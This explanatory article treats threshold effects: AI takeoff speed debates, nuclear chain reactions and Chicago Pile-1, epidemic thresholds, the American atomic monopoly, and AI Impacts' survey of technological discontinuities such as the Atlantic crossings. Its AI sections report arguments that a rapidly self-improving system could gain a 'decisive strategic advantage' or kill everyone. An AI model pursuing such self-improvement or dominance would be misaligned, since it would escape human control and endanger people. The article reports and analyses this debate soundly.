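# Threshold effects in technology and intelligence: when gradual improvement brings sudden payoffs

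## What a threshold effect is

A threshold effect is a large change in an outcome that follows from a small change in an input or a capability near a particular value. Suppose the nearest island is 100 kilometres offshore, and boatbuilders on the mainland add 5 kilometres a year to the distance their boats can safely cover. For years, the extra range only improves the fishing slightly. Then another 5-kilometre gain takes the range from 97 to 102 kilometres, and the boats can reach the island's timber, harbour and customers.

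The example of the boats and the island, though not the distances, comes from *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, a review by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of artificial intelligence. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a machine that can do the whole range of human mental work. AI systems have improved fairly steadily by many measures, and the worry is that steady improvement could at some point abruptly change who is rich or powerful.

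### Input, capability and payoff

The builders' timber, money and hours of work are the input. The distance a boat can cover is its capability, meaning what it can do, measured on some scale. The payoff is what that distance brings the owner, which might be fish, trade or, in a harsher world, possession of the island. People often talk about "sudden progress" without saying which of the three changed suddenly, though the distinction matters a great deal.

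In the island case, the input and the capability both rise smoothly and only the payoff jumps. But suppose the builders, on the same yearly budget, invent a new kind of sail that doubles the range from 110 kilometres to 220. The capability then jumps while the input stays steady. If the next island is 500 kilometres away, the payoff hardly changes.

AI Impacts gives a reason to expect payoffs to grow more smoothly than capabilities. Suppose guns become a hundred times more useful once their bullets pass 500 metres per second, and the best guns now reach 100. Gunmakers will put effort into the faster gun until it costs nearly a hundred times as much to produce. When it arrives, bullet speed jumps from 100 to 500 metres per second, but value for money barely improves, because buyers pay almost a hundred times the price for a hundred times the usefulness.

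AI Impacts calls this a theoretical argument and does not claim to know how well the evidence supports it. The argument also assumes that gunmakers know where the threshold is and can spend money to get closer to it. Nobody knows where the thresholds in intelligence are, according to *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a page from the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on the dangers of AI, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If that is right, developers cannot aim their spending at a threshold in advance, so it may not smooth progress as the gunmakers' spending does.

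### Three shapes of change

"Sudden" covers at least three different shapes. The numbers below are invented, and each row follows some quantity over eight years.

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump in level | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 33 | 34 | 35 | 36 |
| Lasting change in growth rate | 100 | 102 | 104 | 106 | 117 | 128 | 141 | 155 |
| Steep but continuous rise | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |

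In the top row, the quantity rises by one unit a year, then by twenty units at once, then by one a year again. AI Impacts calls such a jump above the earlier trend a discontinuity and measures its size by how many years the same improvement would have taken at the earlier rate, which here is twenty. By the same measure, AI Impacts finds a discontinuity of a little over five years in the record of computer chess ratings in 2007.

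The middle row grows at 2 per cent a year until year four and at 10 per cent afterwards. No single year looks remarkable, but the change matters because it lasts. The quantity doubles in about 35 years at 2 per cent and in about seven years at 10 per cent.

In the bottom row, the quantity doubles every year, so the rule of growth never changes. Yet the last year adds 64 units, while the six years of growth before it added 63 in total. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares this kind of rise to the face of Mount Everest, where every point is only slightly higher or lower than the point a millimetre away, but the slope is still too steep to ski down safely. The essay discusses a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, who predicts about three years between AI systems able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and systems able to do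 all of them. His forecast contains no discontinuity, but that would do little to reassure people living through the change.

Continuous rises differ a good deal in steepness. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) starts from a common model in which a capability A grows at the rate dA/dt = kAʳ, where k is a constant and r sets how strongly the present level feeds back into further growth. With r = 0 the capability rises in a straight line. With r = 1 it rises exponentially, like the bottom row of the table. With any r above 1 it approaches a vertical asymptote, a fixed date before which it passes every finite level. If r = 2, k = 1, the starting level is 1 and time is measured in years, the capability reaches 2 after six months, 4 after nine months and 100 after about 361 days. At one year the formula gives no value. Ord also finds a narrow class of curves between the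 exponential and the asymptote, such as the solution to dA/dt = A log A, that grow faster than any exponential but never reach infinity in a finite time. He doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite, and the model is supposed to fit only for a while before it fails.

AI Impacts points out that a feedback loop does not strictly produce a discontinuity, since each step is only a little faster than the last. It adds that if the growth rate became high enough soon enough, the result would seem much like a discontinuity to people.

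### Time scale and choice of measure

How often an observer looks partly determines which of the three shapes they see. Suppose a colony of bacteria doubles every hour and fills its dish at midnight. It covers half the dish at eleven, a sixteenth at eight, and about one part in seventeen million at the previous midnight. Daily photographs would show what looks like an empty dish and then a full one, while a film taken through a microscope would show regular doubling. If Anyone Builds It uses a version of this example to argue that by the time the colony is visible to the naked eye, most of the time for doing something about it has gone.

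Looking at too short a period can also hide a change. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, another Astral Codex Ten essay, presents British output across the Industrial Revolution as one smooth exponential curve, with no visible revolution. In Hanson and Yudkowsky's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), the economist Robin Hanson looks at the whole human past and counts the arrival of humans, farming and industry as the last three strong transitions in growth. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a change in growth rate that takes several generations looks like a corner on a graph of ten thousand years but is barely visible on a graph of fifty.

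Whether progress looks sudden depends as much on the choice of measure as on the time scale. AI Impacts expects miles per dollar to change more jerkily for the Xootr, one brand of scooter, than for scooters in general, and more jerkily for scooters than for transport as a whole. When the first Xootr was made, the number in the world went from zero to one, which is an infinite discontinuity on the years-of-progress measure, so AI Impacts treats such first appearances separately. A narrow enough measure will usually show a jump, so a claim of sudden change means little unless it is based on a measure that people cared about beforehand.

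Broad measures have the opposite fault and can hide a rise until late. *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a post on the forum LessWrong, divides the economy into a part that AI drives and a part that it does not. As an example with invented numbers, suppose the AI part starts at 1 and doubles every year, while the rest starts at 1,000 and grows by 3 per cent a year. Total output grows by about 3 per cent in the first year, 12 per cent in the eighth, 30 per cent in the tenth and 61 per cent in the twelfth. Someone who saw only the total would see years of modest growth and then an upheaval, even though the AI part grew at the same rate throughout.

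The choice of horizontal axis is also disputed. Yudkowsky objected to Hanson's graphs of growth over time, arguing that they should plot improvement against the problem-solving effort that produced it. For most of history the two kinds of graph lead to similar expectations, because the human brain, which supplies the effort, has stayed much the same. If a machine's improvements made it better at improving itself, the graph against effort could keep its old shape while the graph against time bent sharply upwards.

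### Five mechanisms

Smooth progress can turn into an abrupt payoff by several routes, and five of them recur across physics, biology, economic history, war and AI.

- Feedback can pass one-for-one replacement: a chain in which each event causes slightly fewer than one new event on average dies out, and a chain in which each causes slightly more than one grows, as neutrons do in a large enough mass of uranium.
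- Other progress may count for nothing until one requirement is in place, as a better harbour does nothing for trade with an island that the boats cannot reach.
- When two rivals are near parity, a small gain in strength can turn one side's regular defeats into regular victories.
- Where a product is worth more to each buyer the more other people have it, adoption can crawl for years and then, past a certain number of users, carry itself along.
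- In a task where every step must succeed, small gains per step multiply: a worker who gets each of twenty steps right 90 per cent of the time finishes 12 per cent of such tasks, and a worker who gets each right 99 per cent of the time finishes 82 per cent.

These produce different kinds of change. Passing one-for-one replacement changes a growth rate from negative to positive, but the quantity itself may stay small for some time. Supplying a missing requirement changes a level, often at once. Twenty-step tasks give a continuous curve that is steep near the top of the scale, so someone who tests the worker only at 90 and 99 per cent might mistake it for a jump.

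### The question about intelligence

Some people think that gradual gains in intelligence, in brains or in machines, could reach a point past which the benefits suddenly become much larger. They often use chimpanzees as an example. Chimpanzee brains differ from human brains only in size and a few details of wiring, yet only humans have been to the moon.

The argument about machines goes back to the statistician Irving John Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. His reasoning implies that machine intelligence would increase, but doesn't establish how fast.

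Hanson and Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, argued about speed in a long exchange of blog posts in late 2008. They called the disputed event "foom", which Hanson describes in *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now* as one small system quickly becoming far more powerful than the rest of the world combined. Hanson thought this unlikely because tools become effective through thousands of small insights that build up across a large community, and no small team can supply them all. Yudkowsky answered in *Hard Takeoff* (2008) that an AI rewriting its own methods should either stall or improve explosively, since anything in between would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate.

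The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the debate much of its vocabulary in the book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to AI Impacts, Bostrom classified the transition from human-level to far greater machine intelligence by how long it takes: decades or centuries in a slow takeoff, months or years in a moderate one, and minutes to days in a fast one. *Superintelligence 6*, part of a reading guide to the book, gives Bostrom's formula for the speed: the rate of change in intelligence equals optimization power (the effort put into improving the system) divided by recalcitrance (how hard the system is to improve). Doubling the effort and halving the difficulty therefore makes progress four times as fast. Bostrom also asked whether a fast takeoff could give one project a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough for complete world domination.

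Bostrom's categories leave it unclear when a takeoff has begun or ended. In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test that anyone could apply to published statistics. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. World output now grows just under 3 per cent a year, so it doubles about every 25 years. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 per cent a year. Christiano expects a slow takeoff, partly because whoever can build an impressive system could probably have built a slightly less impressive one a little earlier, and that earlier system would already have changed a good deal. Even a slow takeoff by this definition can be fast by present standards. The invented economy above, with its AI part doubling every year, counts as slow because its output grows two and a half times between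 years seven and eleven and never quite doubles within one year.

There is no agreed answer. AI Impacts finds none of the arguments for a large discontinuity near AGI convincing, but does not consider them decisively refuted. If Anyone Builds It answers the question in its title with "Probably". Yudkowsky and Soares's larger claim, that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, does not depend on that answer, because they expect the same outcome whether AI improves slowly or quickly. They think thresholds would affect how long people can safely wait before acting.

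## Nuclear chain reactions and epidemics

How long people can safely wait before acting depends partly on whether a threshold gives warning. The physicists who built the first nuclear reactor, in Chicago in 1942, had to know before they started whether theirs would, because they were working under the stands of a university sports ground. It did, since they could measure how close they were to the threshold as they built. When they crossed it, the reactor produced about half a watt.

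### How a chain reaction grows or dies out

A neutron is an uncharged particle found in atomic nuclei. When one strikes a nucleus of uranium-235, the nucleus may split into two lighter ones. This process, called fission, releases energy and an average of 2.43 new neutrons, according to a training page from the International Atomic Energy Agency. Each new neutron could split another nucleus, but many don't, because they escape through the surface of the material or are absorbed by impurities or the more common form of uranium.

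The University of Idaho's *Neutron multiplication factor* defines the reproduction number k as the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. If 100 neutrons lead to 99 in the next generation, k is 0.99 and the reaction is "subcritical". If they lead to 101, k is 1.01 and the reaction is "supercritical". When k is exactly 1, the reaction is "critical" and continues at a constant level.

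After n generations, the number of neutrons is the starting number multiplied by kⁿ. Suppose a chain starts with a million neutrons. After ten generations the difference is still small, with about 904,000 neutrons if k is 0.99 and 1,105,000 if k is 1.01. After 1,000 generations there are about 43 neutrons if k is 0.99 and 21 billion if k is 1.01, so a 2 per cent difference in k makes the final number nearly 500 million times larger.

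The underlying physics is the same whether k is below or above 1. Adding uranium makes the pile bigger, so a smaller share of the neutrons escapes through the surface and k rises gradually. *If Anyone Builds It* uses this as an analogy for machine intelligence, though whether intelligence has anything that works like k is a separate question.

### The warning below the threshold

A pile of uranium always contains some neutrons, because a few nuclei split spontaneously. Suppose 1,000 of these stray neutrons join each generation and k is 0.9. Each 1,000 leads to 900 neutrons in the next generation, then 810, then 729, and so on. The number of neutrons per generation therefore settles at 1,000 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …), which is 10,000.

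In general, a subcritical pile multiplies its steady source by 1/(1 − k), which is 10 times at k = 0.9, 100 times at 0.99 and 1,000 times at 0.999. *Effect Of Reactivity Changes On Subcritical Multiplication* (1993), part of a U.S. Department of Energy handbook on reactor theory, gives an example in which a source of 1,000 neutrons a second produces a neutron level of 2,500 at k = 0.6 and 71,400 at k = 0.986.

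So the count climbs well before the reaction can sustain itself, doubling every time the gap between k and 1 halves. A plot of one divided by the count falls towards zero as the pile approaches the threshold, and experimenters can extend the curve to estimate where the threshold lies.

However, the count takes longer to settle as k approaches 1. It comes within 1 per cent of its final level after about 44 generations when k is 0.9, but takes about 460 when k is 0.99. Someone who reads the count too early will therefore underestimate its final level, and this is most likely when k is close to 1, where accuracy matters most.

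### Chicago Pile-1

The Italian physicist Enrico Fermi led the team that built Chicago Pile-1 in October and November 1942. The pile was a large, flattened ball of graphite blocks with lumps of uranium and uranium oxide spaced through it. The graphite slowed the neutrons, which made them more likely to split uranium-235.

The team built the pile in layers about ten centimetres thick. Every night they left a piece of indium foil near the centre, where neutrons made it radioactive, and in the morning they measured its activity. Some of the results from *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (Fermi, 1952) are below.

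| Layers built | Activity of the foil (counts per minute) | Effective radius squared, divided by activity |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 |
| 29 | 221 | 229 |
| 36 | 470 | 149 |
| 47 | 1,940 | 52 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 |

The middle column rises ever more steeply, which makes it hard to extend by eye. The right-hand column is easier to extend. The physicist Henry Smyth explains the method in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the American government's official account of the bomb project. If the material were only just good enough to sustain a reaction in a pile of infinite size, the activity would grow with the square of the radius and the right-hand column would stay constant. In better material the column falls, and it reaches zero where the real pile becomes critical. Fermi put that point at about layer 56.

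The forecast improved as the pile grew. A straight line through the figures for layers 29 and 36 reaches zero at about layer 49, while a line through those for layers 51 and 54 reaches it just before layer 56. The early forecast erred on the safe side because it put the threshold too early. Calculations made before construction erred in the other direction. Smyth reports that the pile became critical at three quarters of the height predicted by the most cautious estimates, because earlier experiments had underestimated k. Builders who relied on those estimates and took no measurements could have passed the threshold without knowing it.

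To prevent this, the team put strips of cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, into slots in the pile well before it reached layer 56. Any one strip was enough to keep k below 1. They stopped building at layer 57.

The U.S. Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982) describes what happened on 2 December. Fermi had the physicist George Weil pull out the last control rod a little at a time. After each pull, the neutron count rose and then levelled off where Fermi had predicted. Late in the morning, a safety rod slammed into the pile because its trigger point was too low, and Fermi suggested lunch. In mid-afternoon, Weil pulled the control rod out another foot, and this time the count kept rising. The team shut the reaction down after 28 minutes.

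### Why there was time to react

With all the cadmium out, k was about 1.0006, and Fermi found that the intensity doubled about once a minute. That is surprisingly slow, given how quickly one fission leads to the next. Most neutrons from a fission are "prompt", meaning they appear at once. In an example from the U.S. Department of Energy's *Reactor Theory (Neutron Characteristics)* (1993), a generation of prompt neutrons lasts 0.00005 seconds. At that pace, with the same k, the intensity would double about 17 times a second.

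But a small share of neutrons, 0.65 per cent in the same example, come from the radioactive decay of fission products and appear about 12.5 seconds later on average. They raise the average generation time to 0.0065 × 12.5 seconds, or about 0.08 seconds. The intensity then grows by 0.06 per cent every 0.08 seconds and doubles in about a minute and a half. This is close to what Fermi saw, given that the generation times are for a textbook reactor rather than his.

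Delayed neutrons keep the reaction under control by setting its pace, but the IAEA page explains that they do so only while k exceeds 1 by less than about 0.7 per cent. Beyond this, prompt neutrons can sustain the chain without waiting for the delayed ones. Brigham Young University's *Lecture 19 notes* show that with prompt neutrons only, a k of 1.001 would multiply the number of neutrons by 117 in one second.

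There are therefore two thresholds close together. Just past k = 1 the reaction grows slowly, and past about 1.007 it grows violently. Chicago Pile-1 had covered less than a tenth of the distance between them. According to Smyth, with a control rod one centimetre from its critical position, the intensity took about four hours to double. People who cite the pile as proof that a small step past a threshold causes an explosion are confusing the first threshold with the second.

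Crossing k = 1 had little immediate payoff. Ten days later the team ran the pile at about 200 watts, and went no higher because of the radiation outside the building. The pile was valuable because it opened the way to larger reactors that could turn uranium into plutonium for bombs. Even before it proved that a chain reaction was possible, the army was negotiating with the chemical company DuPont over a plant that would cost $350 million, according to the U.S. Department of Energy history. The first test of a plutonium bomb came in July 1945, more than two and a half years after the pile first ran.

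### Epidemics

An infectious disease can pass the same threshold. Its reproduction number, R, is the average number of people one infected person infects when nobody is immune. When R is below 1, the same sum as for neutrons gives an average of 1/(1 − R) cases for each case that arrives from outside, including that first case. At R = 0.9 that is ten cases, very few in a city of a million.

Above 1 an epidemic can grow, but it uses up its fuel in a way that Fermi's pile, in 28 minutes, did not. People who recover are immune, at least in the simplest model, so the disease finds fewer and fewer people to infect. The epidemic theory that William Kermack and Anderson McKendrick published in 1927 leads to an equation for the share of the population, z, that has caught the disease by the end:

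z = 1 − exp(−Rz)

Suppose a share z of a large, evenly mixed population catches the disease, and each infected person exposes R others chosen at random, some of whom may already have had it. The average person is then exposed Rz times. Because exposures are random, the chance of never being exposed is exp(−Rz). This must equal the share who escape infection, so 1 − z = exp(−Rz). The equation has no simple solution for z, but a computer can easily solve it numerically.

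| R | Share infected by the end |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | close to 0 |
| 1.0 | close to 0 |
| 1.01 | 2% |
| 1.1 | 18% |
| 1.5 | 58% |
| 2.0 | 80% |
| 3.0 | 94% |

The share infected rises steeply but continuously once R passes 1. Each extra 0.01 in R adds almost two percentage points just above 1 and practically nothing just below it, so a graph of the table would have a corner at 1 but no gap. A health department that lowers R from 1.1 to 0.9 prevents infection in 18 per cent of the population, while lowering it from 3 to 2.8 prevents infection in only about 2 per cent.

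The size of an epidemic is also a poor guide to its speed. Suppose five days pass between a case and the cases it causes. At R = 2, the number of new cases per generation grows from 1 to 10,000 in a little over two months. At R = 1.1, this takes about 16 months, and for much of that time the outbreak would be hard to distinguish from a chance cluster of cases.

Chance also affects whether a single case starts a large outbreak. In the simplest version of the model, where everyone is equally infectious, the same equation gives the probability that it does. At R = 1.1, this is only 18 per cent, so more than four in five introductions die out even though the disease is past its threshold. A few introductions that die out are therefore weak evidence that R is below 1.

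People don't mix evenly, and many stay at home when they hear that a disease is spreading. Both usually make an outbreak smaller than the equation predicts. They can also make the threshold hard to measure, but they don't remove it.

### The jump in explosive power

A bomb has to go well past the second nuclear threshold quickly, because the heat of the reaction soon blows the material apart and ends the chain. Its neutrons stay fast, so each generation lasts only about ten billionths of a second. If each fission led to two more, about 80 generations would split roughly every atom in a kilogram of uranium in less than a millionth of a second, and the last generation would release half of the energy.

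Explosives had taken about a thousand years to go from around half the power of TNT per unit weight to around twice its power. The first nuclear weapons had about 4,500 times the power of TNT per unit weight, according to Grace (2020), *Discontinuous progress in history*. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that this jump equalled about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. Other ways of drawing the earlier trend still give more than 3,000 years. The comparison slightly understates the jump, since it counts the weight of the whole nuclear bomb but only the explosive filling of the ordinary ones.

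AI Impacts thinks the enormous gap between the energy in chemical bonds and the energy in atomic nuclei caused the jump in explosive power more directly than the chain reaction did. That seems right about the size of the jump, since a chain reaction in a material that stored no more energy than TNT would make a bomb no stronger than TNT. The threshold helps to explain why the jump came all at once, because half the necessary uranium can't sustain a chain reaction. Grace lists two more possible causes. The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb, spent about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, and by the time scientists understood that such a weapon was possible, it was already worth a vast effort to develop one.

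On AI Impacts' figures, the first nuclear weapons were no cheaper than ordinary explosives for the same explosive power, and may have been much more expensive. In 2014 dollars, a ton of TNT cost about $10,500 in 1920. An early plutonium bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, counting only the expense of making one more bomb, or $111,000 if a share of the whole Manhattan Project is included. AI Impacts' argument about the gunmakers would predict this jump in capability without a jump in value for money.

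The evidence is thin, as AI Impacts acknowledges. Its estimate of the cost of one more bomb comes from an anecdote: the pilot of the Nagasaki raid told an admiral that his bomb had cost about $25 million. The average cost assumes that nine bombs were built by mid-1946, a count taken from a question-and-answer website. Official stockpile figures suggest at least twelve, which would lower the average to about $83,000. The price of TNT also leaves out the casing and everything else in an ordinary bomb.

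Cost per ton of explosive power may also be the wrong measure of payoff. In March 1945 about 280 American bombers burned much of Tokyo in one night and killed perhaps 100,000 people. At Hiroshima a single bomber did damage on a similar scale. Needing so few bombers was a large gain for an air force that had to find crews and aircraft and expected to lose some of them, even if the explosive power itself was not cheap. The cost per ton fell later. AI Impacts estimates it at about $400 for a set of American weapons planned in 2013, roughly a fortieth of the cost in 1945.

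### What the American monopoly bought

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from July 1945 until August 1949. This monopoly looks like the best candidate for a case in which a jump in capability gave one owner the chance to dominate everyone else. Japan surrendered within days of the attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but the Soviet Union had also just declared war on it, and historians dispute whether the bombs or the Soviet declaration mattered more.

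After that, the monopoly was much weaker than it sounds. According to declassified figures, the United States had 2 bombs in 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. The nine bombs of 1946, at about 20,000 tons of TNT each, had a combined power of about 180,000 tons. The Allies had dropped about 2.7 million tons of ordinary bombs in the European war, and Germany had fought on until armies occupied it. Each early plutonium bomb also took a large crew about two days to assemble, and through 1948 only about 30 American aircraft could carry one.

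In June 1948 the Soviet Union cut off the roads, railways and canals to the western half of Berlin, which American, British and French troops occupied. The American monopoly on atomic bombs did not prevent the blockade. President Harry Truman sent B-29s, the type of bomber that had attacked Hiroshima, to bases in Britain, but the ones he sent could not carry atomic bombs. The Western allies supplied the city by air, and Joseph Stalin, the Soviet leader, lifted the blockade in May 1949. He never ordered his forces to shoot down the transport planes. This may have been partly because he feared the bomb, but any war with the United States would have been a grave risk for a country that had just lost more than 20 million people.

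The Soviet Union tested its own bomb on 29 August 1949. Spies had given it detailed information about the American design, and Hiroshima had shown that such a weapon worked. A reactor much like Fermi's had started up in Moscow in December 1946, four years after his. The American bomb was a jump worth 7,000 years of earlier progress in explosives, but it gave the United States a lead of about four years.

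Historians disagree about how much influence the bomb had in those years. Gar Alperovitz's *Atomic Diplomacy* (1965) argues that it made American leaders much tougher towards Moscow from the summer of 1945, and that the hope of gaining this advantage contributed to the decision to use it against Japan. David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) finds that the American monopoly made Stalin more careful about anything that might lead to war, but also more stubborn in negotiations, because he did not want to look frightened. In 1949 Winston Churchill claimed that only the American bomb had kept the Soviet army out of Western Europe, but Holloway doubts that Stalin intended to invade.

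## Crossing the Atlantic, and how often technologies jump

A telegraph cable across the Atlantic can't carry messages between the continents until it is complete, just as a nuclear bomb can't work until it has enough uranium for a chain reaction. Until 1858 all news between Europe and North America went by ship, and the fastest steamers, at about 14 knots (16 miles an hour), took about nine days. Over the next hundred years a cable, an aeroplane and a missile each beat the record for crossing the Atlantic by a margin that would have taken centuries to achieve at the earlier rate of progress.

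### The telegraph cables of 1858 and 1866

Telegraphs already worked well on land when the American businessman Cyrus Field led five attempts to lay a cable under the Atlantic between 1857 and 1866. In 1865 his ship had laid more than a thousand miles of cable when it snapped and the end sank. The cable was useless for sending news across the Atlantic until Field's company came back to complete it.

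The 1858 cable crossed the Atlantic, but its signals were so weak that operators had to confirm and repeat them. According to Conversable Economist's *When Information Flows Became Fast* (2018), a 98-word message from Queen Victoria took 16 hours, and President James Buchanan's 149-word reply took 10. An engineer then raised the voltage, which destroyed the insulation after about 400 messages. Grace calculates that a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. At the speed of Buchanan's reply, a ship would have been faster only for messages of more than about 3,200 words.

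AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* estimates that the 1858 telegraph cable increased the speed of a 140-character message by as much as 2,085 years of progress at the earlier rate would have. The number is so large mainly because ships had improved slowly, gaining about 3 knots in the previous 15 years. The cable carried a short message at the equivalent of about 455 knots.

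The 1866 cable was much faster, carrying a short message across the Atlantic in a few minutes, or at about 35,000 knots. In knots, this gain was about 80 times as large as the gain from the 1858 cable, but it counts as a discontinuity of only 1,335 years because the earlier trend now included the 1858 cable. Measured against the trend for ships alone, it would have been more than 160,000 years. The size of a discontinuity in years therefore depends heavily on which earlier trend is used.

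People celebrated the first transatlantic cable with parades, but its owners then went eight years without a working line. The second was profitable right away, according to The Durango Herald. Cotton merchants in New York could act on recent Liverpool prices instead of prices more than a week old, and prices in the two cities moved closer together.

The jump disappears on a broader measure. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) multiplies the information a system can carry per second by the distance it can carry it. Between 1840 and 2015, the record on this measure never jumped by more than ten years' progress. AI Impacts has since warned of uncorrected errors in this work, but thinks they probably don't affect the conclusion.

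### The flight of 1919

In June 1919 the British aviators John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew a converted bomber from Newfoundland to Ireland in about 16 hours. They averaged 106 knots, four times the speed of the fastest ocean liner. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic passenger travel* counts this as a discontinuity of 351 years.

The record for liners had risen from about 11 knots in 1841 to 26 in 1909, an average of 0.22 knots a year. The aeroplane added 80 knots, which would have taken about 361 years at that rate. Subtracting the nearly ten years that had passed since the last record leaves 351 years.

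Aeroplanes did not suddenly become fast in 1919. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, or 26 knots, and the record-holding liner averaged the same speed in 1909. If the aeroplane could have crossed the ocean at that speed, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. Grace adds that it was probably not ahead at all, because a brief top speed is not comparable with an average over a whole voyage.

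Early aeroplanes, including the Wrights', flew only a few hundred feet, and a non-stop Atlantic crossing takes about 1,600 miles. Range and speed both improved over the next sixteen years, but the gains in speed did not affect the record for the fastest Atlantic crossing because no aeroplane could get across. When range reached 1,600 miles, the record reflected all those gains at once.

If this explanation is right, aeroplane speeds in general should not have jumped in 1919, and they didn't. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) finds only one discontinuity of more than ten years in airspeed records between 1903 and 1976, in 1956.

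Stopping along the way did not make up for a lack of range. A few weeks before Alcock and Brown's flight, an American flying boat crossed the Atlantic in several hops. Its longest hop covered more than half the ocean in about 15 hours, but the whole journey took more than ten days, about twice as long as a fast liner took.

The First World War probably made the jump larger. The *Daily Mail* suspended its large prize for the crossing during the war, while military aeroplanes kept improving. An earlier crossing in a slower aeroplane would have beaten the liners by less. Once aeroplanes held the record, further gains in their speed raised it incrementally, and no later aeroplane produced a discontinuity of more than 25 years.

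The commercial payoff came slowly. Alcock and Brown's bomber carried two men and some mail. An airline needed aircraft that could make the crossing and were also safe, comfortable and cheap enough to fill with passengers. The transport geographers Bowen and Rodrigue consider a later non-stop crossing, in 1927, a key event for civil aviation. Regular passenger flights by aeroplane across the North Atlantic began only in 1939, and ships carried most passengers until the late 1950s.

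### The missile of 1957

An aeroplane can fly a long way slowly because its wings hold it up for as long as the fuel lasts. A ballistic missile burns its fuel in the first few minutes and then coasts like a thrown stone. To stay up long enough to go far, it must be going fast when its engine stops.

A little school physics shows how fast. Ignore the air and the curve of the Earth, and launch the missile at 45 degrees, the angle that gives the longest range. Its horizontal speed u then equals its upward speed. Gravity, g, takes u/g seconds to stop the climb and the same time again to bring the missile down, so it covers a distance R of u × 2u/g. Rearranging gives:

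u = √(gR/2)

For a range of 1,600 miles, u is about 6,900 knots. In AI Impacts' data on Atlantic crossings, the fastest aircraft before 1957 was a 1945 airliner that averaged 288 knots.

The German V-2 rocket of 1944 had a range of about 320 kilometres, which requires a horizontal speed of about 2,400 knots by the same formula. Rockets were already about eight times as fast as that airliner, but they could not cross the Atlantic.

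In August 1957, the Soviet R-7 became the first missile to fly an intercontinental distance. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* estimates its speed at about 10,000 knots, a jump equal to about 500 years of progress at the previous rate. At that speed, a weapon would take about 24 minutes to get from Moscow to New York, instead of about 14 hours.

AI Impacts is unsure of the R-7's speed, and thinks it could have been as low as 5,000 knots. This uncertainty hardly matters, because the jump would be less than 100 years only if the missile's horizontal speed were below 2,314 knots, and a missile that slow would fall to earth within 300 kilometres. The data also omit some fast military aircraft, such as a British Canberra jet bomber that flew from Northern Ireland to Newfoundland at nearly 400 knots in 1951. Including that flight would shrink the jump somewhat,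 but the R-7 would still have been about 25 times as fast as the Canberra.

Grace argues that someone watching the trends could have forecast this jump. Rockets were improving faster than aeroplanes, and a rocket needed to fly far faster than the existing record to cross the ocean, so the first one with enough range was bound to raise the record sharply. If rockets had improved only as fast as aeroplanes, aeroplanes could have reached missile speeds first, and there might have been no jump. The formula gives the rough size of the jump years in advance, but not the date, which depended on money and engineering.

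The R-7 was less impressive as a weapon than its speed suggests. New Space Economy reports that it took up to 20 hours to prepare for launch, needed huge sites that were impossible to hide, and became operational only in 1959. With that much preparation, a bomber that was ready to take off could have reached the target first. Better missiles soon replaced it. The R-7 also put the first artificial satellite, Sputnik, into orbit in October 1957, less than two months after the rocket's long-range test.

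### How often such jumps happen

AI Impacts studied these crossings as part of a survey of technological progress that ran from 2015 to 2020. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes how the researchers collected about 90 suggestions of technologies that might have jumped. They asked on social media, offered a reward and searched Google Images for abrupt graphs. They then looked for data, and ended up with 38 trends in about 21 areas. (The opening of Grace's post gives 37 trends, but its summary gives 38.)

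The researchers calculated the discontinuity for each new record in a trend, as in the example of the 1919 flight. They ignored discontinuities of less than ten years and called those of more than a hundred years "large". If they judged the earlier trend clear enough for the new record to be a real departure from it, they called the discontinuity "robust".

They found 88 discontinuities of ten years or more, but only ten events that caused a large and robust one. Apart from the four Atlantic crossings and the first nuclear weapons, these were:

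- the Pyramid of Djoser in Egypt, built in about 2650 BC
- the *Great Eastern*, the enormous steamship of 1858 that later laid the second Atlantic cable
- the Paris Gun, a German cannon of the First World War that fired shells 25 miles high
- the George Washington Bridge in New York
- a ceramic found in 1987 to conduct electricity without resistance at a much higher temperature than any earlier material

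Of the 38 trends, 32 per cent had at least one large, robust discontinuity, and on average these jumps made up about 14 per cent of a trend's total progress. AI Impacts treats the 32 per cent as a loose upper limit for technology in general, because it went looking for jumps. The Atlantic is heavily over-represented, with four of the ten events, and the 1919 flight counts in two separate trends.

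Some of the results depend on which curve the researchers fitted to the earlier data. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any previous ship. Against an exponential trend, it was about 400 years ahead of its time. But the sizes of British warships fit a curve that heads towards infinity in the late 1860s, and on that curve the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early. Ships did not keep growing along that curve, and by many measures nobody built a bigger ship for about forty years.

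### Jumps and faster growth

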